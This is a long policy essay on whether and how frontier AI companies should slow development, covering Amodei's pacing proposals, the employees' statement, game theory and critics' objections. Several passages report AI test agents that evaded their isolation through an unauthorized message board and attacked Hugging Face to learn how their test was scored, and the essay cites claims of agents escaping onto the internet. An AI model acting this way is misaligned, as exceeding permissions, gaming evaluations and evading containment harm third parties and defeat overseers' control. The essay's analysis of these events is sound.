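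All these founders may have been sincere. In 2016 the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. When many people separately decide whether to do something that affects everyone, the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to go ahead. Many researchers must have wondered whether to start a safer AI company, and those who did so were presumably the most confident in their own carefulness, though not necessarily the most careful.

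A defender can reply that the argument applies only to companies that really are safer, and that one founder's mistaken claim doesn't refute another's correct one. This is true, but a founder can't easily tell whether their own claim is correct. Zarkesh describes how this judgment can become distorted. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of other developers, so the more charitably its staff see OpenAI, the harder it becomes to defend their own work. He says he did not recognize the full extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. Thompson (2026) likewise argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively.

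Nate Soares thinks superintelligence would almost surely kill everyone, but he does not dismiss outright the view that a cautious company should stay at the frontier. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he asks whether it is moral to build such a technology if you think you can do it more safely than the competition, and says he has no confident answer. He is confident only that anyone who builds it must also do everything in their power "to change the circumstances" that seem to require it.

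### Mowshowitz's criticism and Amodei's reply

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of encouraging a race toward superintelligence. That might be justified if the safety practices Anthropic spreads were good enough, but in December 2026 he called their "top" "still woefully inadequate." If he is right, the three points in the sum should be closer to zero, because rivals could copy everything Anthropic does and still lose control of their models. He thinks the strategy makes sense only for someone who believes that competent execution and moderate caution will make the risk acceptable, and he thinks Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it.

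Amodei had already answered a related criticism in October, from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. Calvin's list of complaints included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research and Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei replied that much of the list followed from the company's strategy, because the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company using them is at the frontier. *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026) overstates this as a claim that the strategy works only at the frontier. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, including the "second place" comment, and listed nine decisions that he said had hurt it commercially while making AI safer.

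The nine decisions are a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic is insincere, but they do little to answer the objection that it speeds up AI development. A company can sacrifice a lot for its safeguards and still make the whole field move faster. Amodei comes closer to answering that objection in his November essay, where he proposes legal speed limits that would also bind his rivals.

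### Which practices rivals have copied

The clearest example is the scaling policy, a company's published rules on which safeguards it must have before it trains or releases models of a given capability. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. In its own review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within months, and that some companies also built filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Even CA23, a critic of the company's strategy, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

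Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit for the spread of these policies, though. Its own policy drew on the ideas of an outside group of evaluators, now called METR. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks at a second summit in Seoul the following May. Google DeepMind released its framework only days before the Seoul meeting. Anthropic had given the others a template and shown that a company could operate under one, but it is hard to say how many would have followed its example without pressure from governments.

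Embarrassment also seems to help. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without the usual safety report, and xAI published one the next month. More recently, Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint body to set safety standards, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

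Some safety techniques that spread also make AI more capable. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which then made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell, so it would count on both sides of the sum above. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that people in the field often debated whether this was "really" safety research, and maintained that it was.

Rivals can also copy a company that weakens its safety commitments. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Williams and Freund worried that others would use this as an excuse to weaken their own. But they welcomed a new clause in which Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

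The proviso about cost may matter most. Rivals have mostly copied safeguards they could afford, and a good example will not be enough to spread those that no company can manage alone. Anthropic reports that it put its current protections against chemical and biological weapons in place at reasonable expense, and some rivals have copied safeguards of this kind. But it warns that the stronger protections it once planned for more capable models might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action." One example is security good enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, which researchers at RAND, a policy institute, consider impossible at present.

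## The view that companies should slow down only together

People who hold this view agree that AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. But they expect that a company that slows down by itself would lose its influence without reducing the danger much. So they attach conditions to their promises, or ask governments to set rules that bind all companies at once.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too, and he said he thought so. Two hunger strikers outside his London office had demanded a similar statement four months earlier, but conditional only on the other major companies pausing. A condition that includes every country is far harder to meet. Amodei said at the same meeting that he would also prefer a slower timetable, and was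 confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with a single request. It had 1,134 signatories that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by the time Fist and Khan discussed it on the blog Noahpinion. Nearly half of the first signatories worked at Anthropic, and most of the rest worked at OpenAI and Google. They included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

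The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Society might therefore "need the option to buy time." But competition makes every company and country reluctant to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

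The statement does not ask anyone to slow down now, which probably helped it attract so many signatories. Someone who thought a slowdown might be necessary in five years could sign it alongside someone who wanted one immediately. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of what the companies would give up. Employees give up little by signing a statement their employer has endorsed, although 267 of the first signatories withheld their names, perhaps because some of them thought signing could hurt them.

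Several signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that companies must coordinate to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

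Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It could matter a great deal if each company would sincerely rather slow down with its rivals than race ahead of them. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Suppose a company scores the possible outcomes like this, with invented numbers:

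| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 8 | 5 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down scores 10*p* on average and racing scores 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*). Slowing down is better only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. With three rivals, any one of which could spoil the result by racing, the company would need to be about 90% sure that each would slow down (0.9³ is roughly 0.73). A company could therefore want a slowdown and still have good reason to race. Public statements could help by making it more confident that the others would slow down.

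If the 8 were a 12, the company would most like to race while its rival held back, and it would race whatever it expected the rival to do. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Statements of intent achieve nothing here, because each company would gain by breaking its word. Only inspections and penalties would hold them to a deal. An outsider can't easily tell which situation the companies are in, since a company in either one has reason to say it would slow down if the others did.

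### Why Amodei wanted a slowdown by September

Six weeks after signing a statement that asked only for the option to slow down, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind.

One was the speed of AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it had become better at building its own successors. He saw this starting across the industry, including at Anthropic, and thought it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

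The other was an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large number of AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, the outside group of evaluators, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their assigned task. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, more than to steal the answers.

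Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to a shared message board, and noticed this only after the attack. Axios reported that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to take comfort from that, because an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast depends on his judgment of how fast capabilities will grow. The incident is better evidence, because hundreds of agents worked together against a target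 nobody had given them, at a company that had strong reasons to prevent it.

The incident is less clearly a reason to slow development. One could reasonably conclude that OpenAI needed better monitoring and stronger isolation, which it could have had without slowing development. The case for a slowdown is that people need time to build and test such defenses, and they have less time when new models come faster. Amodei also writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own, so he doesn't attribute this one to a single company's carelessness.

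### The three steps and their limit

Amodei's plan would not halt training, and he expects that progress "will still seem fast." Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
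2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for this, partly because of antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and on its own, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. This is a real concession, but it doesn't slow development by itself, because evaluators can report that a company has exceeded a limit on the pace of development only after someone has set one.

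Amodei did not support the six-month pause proposed in 2023. He thinks the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, and he compares studying them to solve the problems of later systems to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

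That argument is reasonable for alignment research, but the 2023 letter also called for auditors, regulators and shared safety rules. Governments could have started on those without a more capable model to study. In July 2026 Amodei himself signed a statement that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development. Three years of preparation might have produced some of those tools, though six months almost certainly would not have.

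Competition from China is the plan's most important limit. Amodei writes that a slowdown among democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian states. If they slow down by more than that, he expects Chinese projects that haven't slowed to overtake them and create a serious national security risk. Berkowitz notes that nobody in China was having the same change of heart.

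His own figures suggest that this limit is tight. He hopes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But in November he estimated that the American lead over China was rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Even if American companies used up their entire lead, they would barely reach the shortest delay he hopes for. To delay longer, the United States would have to extend its lead, for example with the export controls on chips that Amodei supports, or persuade China to slow down as well.

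Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws a more drastic conclusion in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argues that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland also wants a shared slowdown eventually, but he would have the United States pause first to get it, whereas Amodei rejects a pause and would hold off on restraint until there is an agreement.

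### What Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed

Musk responded first on 12 September, about an hour after the essay appeared, by quoting it on X and writing "Dario is right." In the post he endorsed Amodei's argument but did not commit SpaceXAI to anything. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. He did, however, sign the 2023 letter. Berkowitz also points out that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centers.

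Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and added that "we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

Hassabis wrote that evening that the essay "points towards the right path forward," though he thought "the details need working through."

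All three endorsed the idea, and Altman also promised to take the step that Anthropic had already taken. In these posts, none of them said how much his company would slow down, when it would start or which rivals would have to join. Berkowitz's summary, that industry moguls "vowed to limit themselves," overstates what they wrote. Still, the endorsements mattered because each man had publicly accepted that the current pace was a problem and would find it harder to deny that later.

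### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei outlined a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He built it on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, its training or its internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
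3. All frontier companies would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The law would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security," as Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him.

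In June, Amodei had asked for aviation-style control over which models reach the public. The November proposal also covers what companies do with a model before release, so it could have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

The waiting period is the most unusual of the five. Amodei describes the use of AI in AI research as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, with no human intervention or understanding. He calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt. To keep companies away from it, he would make them wait 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency lengthen the period substantially.

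A company would keep working during the wait, but with its older models. Suppose a new model would double the speed of research. In a 90-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 45 days with the new model, so the wait delays it by 45 days. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the delay would be 81 days. In general, waiting *W* days to use a model that makes research *s* times as fast delays the company by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI helps researchers only modestly, and the most effect when AI does nearly all the work, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it down.

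Lifland's group has modeled the effect in much more detail. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges. The group also assumes, generously, that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities," so a company might avoid some of the delay by improving its models in many small steps. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait.

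He is more doubtful about blocking models until their safety catches up. He argues that the science of assessing risk is so immature that officials would have to make contested judgments about which models were safe enough. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would not require anyone to prove that a model is safe. But he agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

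Amodei also wants the law to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he says companies that comply should still be open to lawsuits for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much else in the essay, strongly agrees on both points. These positions give some reason to doubt Sacks's suspicion that the whole campaign was an attempt at regulatory capture, because a company that wanted rules mainly for its own convenience would have good reason to ask for a federal standard that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits.

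### What a conditional pledge is worth

A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do gives up nothing as long as they refuse. It might even make the promise because it expects them to refuse, which would let it gain a reputation for caution without slowing down.

Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, thinks the leading company in particular should not decide the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay in front. By this argument, the pledge might do the company little harm even if its condition were met. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

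In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO." He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because the government can back bank supervisors with serious penalties, whereas evaluators invited in by a company have no such power behind them. The November proposal would partly address this objection by making evaluators compulsory and letting the government block models, but only if Congress passes it.

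People who make conditional pledges can reply that slowing down first would be a waste. In the stag hunt above, a company that slows down alone gets the worst score, however sincere it is. Making a pledge requires no sacrifice, but it can still change what rivals expect, and if enough of them make one, slowing down becomes the better choice for each. A pledge also gives outsiders something to hold the company to, because if every rival accepted the terms and the company still refused to slow down, everyone would know it had not meant what it said.

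This reply works only if the company specifies what would trigger its pledge. Hassabis's condition, that every company and every country take part, is so demanding that he will probably never have to act on it. A promise that his company would train no larger model for six months if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI agreed to the same would be much easier to trigger, because only three other companies would have to agree. The September endorsements included no such terms.

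A company can also make its promise depend on its own safety work, so that it doesn't have to wait for anyone else. In November Pachocki proposed that companies individually adopt "common limits" on their models and promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. He would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

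Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could presumably respect a limit on loss and still make its models considerably more capable. Even so, a limit like Pachocki's would restrict a company as soon as the company reached it, whether or not its rivals had adopted one.

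Amodei has also moved somewhat beyond the view that companies should slow down only together. Alongside the November proposal, he announced that Anthropic would adopt its own waiting period and delay its next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait is 14 days, compared with the 60 to 90 he wants the law to impose on everyone. The difference is a rough measure of how much more restraint he thinks his company should exercise with its rivals than alone. If a bill with the longer wait comes before Congress, Anthropic's lobbying on it will be better evidence of his sincerity than either essay.

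## The view that the warnings are overstated and a slowdown would do harm

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips. Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put the president on speaker. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax." According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone* (2026), Trump also said the resistance to AI served people who didn't want it to succeed, possibly "political people" or China.

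Trump was combining three independent claims: the people raising the alarm have an ulterior motive, the danger isn't real, and slowing down would hurt the United States. Each offers a different explanation for why companies warn of extinction but keep building. If the warnings are a ploy, executives keep building because they never believed them. If the warnings are sincere but mistaken, the decision to keep building is more sensible than the warnings. If slowing down is the greater danger, a leader could be right about the risk and still be right to continue.

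### Sacks's challenge and regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised the White House on AI until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. Late on the day Amodei's essay appeared, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they didn't want superintelligence, the easiest thing was "to agree not to build it," since they were the frontier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he also said they should stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel," and stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that if they did not slow down by themselves, he would regard their campaign as regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop."

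Sacks does not oppose all regulation. In a Bloomberg interview that Monday, which the Chinese news site ifeng Tech summarized, he supported transparency standards and audits by genuinely independent auditors. He complained that the companies were treating the safety of their own products as something to bargain with.

The charge of regulatory capture is plausible because large companies can afford rules that small ones can't. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but all the revenue of a startup with sales of $50 million. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* points out that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. A slowdown might also prevent stricter legislation, such as the ban on superintelligence that Senator Sanders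 has proposed. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Hassabis wants a standards body modeled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers, and thinks the industry would probably have to fund it. The established companies could then have considerable influence over the tests that newcomers must pass.

Sacks had already accused Anthropic of trying to stifle competition before the September essay. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his argument that labeling Chinese open-source models as stolen technology would scare off the American startups that build on them. He named the coding company Cursor and the startup Thinking Machines as examples. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs the industry to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue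 keeps accelerating.

Regulatory capture explains why the companies ask for rules that bind their competitors and for permission to talk to one another. Chatbot subscribers sued over the second request within a week. Regulatory capture explains Amodei's November proposal less well, because the law would apply only to companies near the frontier, so most startups would not be covered. But a startup that caught up would come under the law just as it became a serious competitor, so some suspicion of regulatory capture remains.

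A company could best counter the charge by doing what Sacks asked, which is to slow down at some loss to itself and without making the slowdown conditional on a law. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is at least a partial answer. But Sacks's position also has a problem. He was among those who warned that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up, and he calls OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly. If both accepted his challenge, the result would be much the same as the industry-wide slowdown he opposes.

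His alternative, product liability, would also work badly for the largest risks, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $200 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $2 trillion, but the company's expected payment is at most 1% of that, or $20 billion. Liability would give it a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents but very little reason to prevent the end of civilization, after which nobody could sue. Strict liability, which the European Union will extend to standalone software on 9 December 2026, means victims don't have to prove carelessness, but it doesn't solve this problem.

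### Fear as advertising

Another version of the self-serving explanation is that danger sells. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," Huang said in September about alarm over AI and cybersecurity, according to Scribner. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, gave four reasons for calling the talk of a slowdown self-serving, which the Shanghai news site The Paper lists:

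1. Large language models are not really AI and will never become as generally capable as people, so there is nothing to slow down.
2. Competitors are catching up quickly, and a slowdown would favor the companies already in front.
3. Companies need hype before they sell shares to the public, and "we are so powerful that we may be dangerous" is hype.
4. A safety pause would disguise a real slowdown in growth, since the share sales seemed to be slipping.

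Burry's last two reasons would explain opposite decisions, so neither decision is much evidence for his view. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, while Anthropic kept preparing to sell shares. On Burry's account, companies use their warnings as hype when they list and as an excuse when they postpone.

The idea that safety is an excuse for stalled progress is easier to test. If it were true, the companies' models would no longer be improving much. But Amodei's September essay and the outside estimate of Anthropic's speed both indicate that progress has sped up.

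US technology shares slumped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, and Nvidia's fell 3.4%, so investors did not treat the warnings as good publicity for the industry. Anthropic could still benefit, however. It had agreed to $517 billion of computing deals in eleven months, and The Paper cites a view, reported by Axios, that a slower pace could improve the company's finances by reducing that spending.

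OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack is harder to explain as advertising. A company that wanted its products to sound dangerously powerful would have had reason to publicize hundreds of agents breaking into another company's servers. *One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that OpenAI's agents had been escaping onto the internet since May, that the company was only partly open about it at the end of July, and that METR's investigation in August showed the problem to be much worse than the first announcements had implied. Perhaps the company prefers to publicize hypothetical dangers, for which nobody can sue it. If so, its warnings about the future are still weak evidence of sincerity, but it does not exaggerate every danger.

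### Extinction as a distraction from present harms

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an independent AI research institute, object to talk of extinction for a different reason. Within days of the March 2023 pause letter, they and two colleagues replied that AI was already causing harm through the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data on a mass scale, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They argued that talk of an imagined superintelligence makes the software seem responsible for what companies choose to do. They wanted laws that required companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their systems produced.

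Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later traced the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) to ideologies with roots in eugenics. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites them among researchers who dispute the scientific standing of claims about such systems and the motives behind those claims.

This criticism explains well why an executive might sign a statement about extinction but resist rules on training data or data workers' pay, which would cost the company money immediately. The criticism would be weaker if the executives who warn of extinction also supported expensive rules on present harms, or if their warnings distracted no one from those harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on the public in survey experiments with 10,800 people, published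 in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators have limited time, however, so the warnings could still crowd out other bills.

### What self-interest does not explain

Some of the leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI and more than seven years before ChatGPT. Legg gave his warning in 2011, when DeepMind was a small startup with no product. Fear can help a company raise money and recruit researchers even when it has no product, and OpenAI's founders did use it that way. But for that to work, some investors and researchers must already have been afraid, and self-interest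 doesn't explain why they were.

Others who gave the same warning were willing to lose money over it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. He kept them because OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public. Coxon gave up shares when he left Anthropic. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated." If so, Anthropic arranged for an employee to tell the world that it was gambling with people's lives, weeks before it hoped to sell shares to the public.

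Yudkowsky and Soares don't sell an AI model, and the law they want would destroy the frontier companies' business. They do sell a book, but they gave away a thousand copies to mark its first anniversary.

None of this proves that any particular chief executive is sincere. People can believe something and also find it useful, and a company can choose which of its employees' honest fears to publicize, when, and what remedy to propose. Self-interest is therefore a good explanation for the timing of the warnings and the details of the laws companies request, but a poor one for where the fear came from.

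### Sincere but mistaken

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that the fear of extinction from AI is wrong. He thinks humanlike intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and an ability to plan, which language models lack, and that developers will need a different kind of system to achieve it. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. Humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species, he argues, and engineers can give machines other goals. In 2024 he compared worrying about superintelligence to demanding safe transatlantic passenger jets in 1925. Nobody could have made them safe before the jet engine was invented, and engineers later made jets very safe through gradual improvements.

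His doubts about language models have held up least well. Agents built on these models now plan and carry out long tasks, including some that nobody gave them. The Hugging Face attack also weakens his point about domination, because it suggests that an AI system can do harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, such as a better test score, without wanting power.

The comparison with jets is better. Engineers learn from crashes, and the Hugging Face attack was comparable to a small crash. But learning from accidents works only if people survive the worst one to investigate it, and if they can learn from each failure before a bigger one happens.

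Anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary has to explain why so many well-informed people believe in it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi offer a cultural explanation in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They trace the debate to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in the 1990s imagined a sudden leap to superintelligence that would either eliminate humanity or make people like gods. They call it "a scandal" that this dream still shapes the debate. Their history suggests how a whole profession could come to share a mistake, although an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true.

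If the fear were mistaken, the people who know the most about AI might be expected to become calmer over time. Christiano and Anthropic's senior staff have not, which is some evidence that the fear is justified. But Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. LeCun also ran AI research at Meta for years without coming to share their fears.

### Rapid progress with slower effects

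Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is improving quickly, which makes their skepticism harder to dismiss than Burry's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI was comparable to electricity or the internet, and that both utopians and pessimists wrongly treated it as something like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), all three call advanced AI transformative, but think that how soon it transforms society will depend on how quickly people and organizations change.

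Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Anyone who expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly is ignoring this delay, though it may be possible to make the trials faster. They want to reform institutions such as clinical trials. They also want to make society more resilient to AI's risks instead of relying mainly on well-behaved models, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

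They call the opposing view technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome all such obstacles. They attribute it to many AI chief executives and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. If they are right, the same exaggerated belief would explain why companies both warn about superintelligence and race to build it, since a leader who thinks the first superintelligence will decide everything has reason to fear it and to want to build it first.

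They also doubt that AI will soon take over AI research. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, which most tests of this ability use, and its performance on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly, and if such reviewers began to accept the agents' research, that would count heavily against their view. But an agent might speed up AI development without writing a good paper. It could make training code run faster or test thousands of small changes, and both kinds of work are easy to check.

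A larger gap in their argument is that AI may be able to do harm without institutions adopting it, even if its benefits depend on adoption. A hospital has to adopt a new drug before it can cure patients, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without the company adopting them. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that better-defended servers would have stopped the attack, and that this is the kind of resilience they recommend. They also grant that slowing change "can buy valuable time," and object mainly when people make preserving the status quo a goal in itself. Their position therefore supports doing much more than slowing AI down, but gives only weak grounds for ruling out a slowdown.

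### Slowing down as the greater danger

Huang thinks the panic has created a false choice between innovation and safety. "The market forces are already there — we don't need any new laws," he said, as Huamani reports. In his view, each company should pace itself until it is confident in its product. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta likewise says every developer has an incentive to train its models safely, because customers won't want agents that disobey them. On this account, companies keep building because that is how they make AI both useful and safe, and they can be careful without waiting for their rivals to agree.

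Markets do punish many failures, though less reliably when the victims aren't customers. Huang also says that a company should pause if it feels out of control, and he praised Coxon's courage in speaking up. The same week, Altman told a conference in San Francisco that a company's safety commitments should not depend on whether others were responsible, and that it should slow down or stop if safety could not stay ahead of capabilities. Both men therefore agree that a company should sometimes stop by itself, but it may not know when, as OpenAI didn't before the Hugging Face attack.

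Trump thinks a slowdown would harm the country. He called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and criticized states that refuse permits for data centers, which he says make states wealthy. He has also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. If he is right, companies that ask for a slowdown are endangering the country. His argument would be weaker if China's developers slowed down too, but they have shown no sign of doing so. A delay would also hurt patients if AI would otherwise bring cures sooner.

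The argument about China depends on American companies being able to control what they build. If they can't, beating China by six months would only mean that an American company lost control first. The argument also depends on the American lead being worth protecting, yet in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are far better than those it could export before, to approved customers in China. His administration's defenders say such sales keep China dependent on American technology, but the sales also give Chinese developers more computing power, which could help them catch up.

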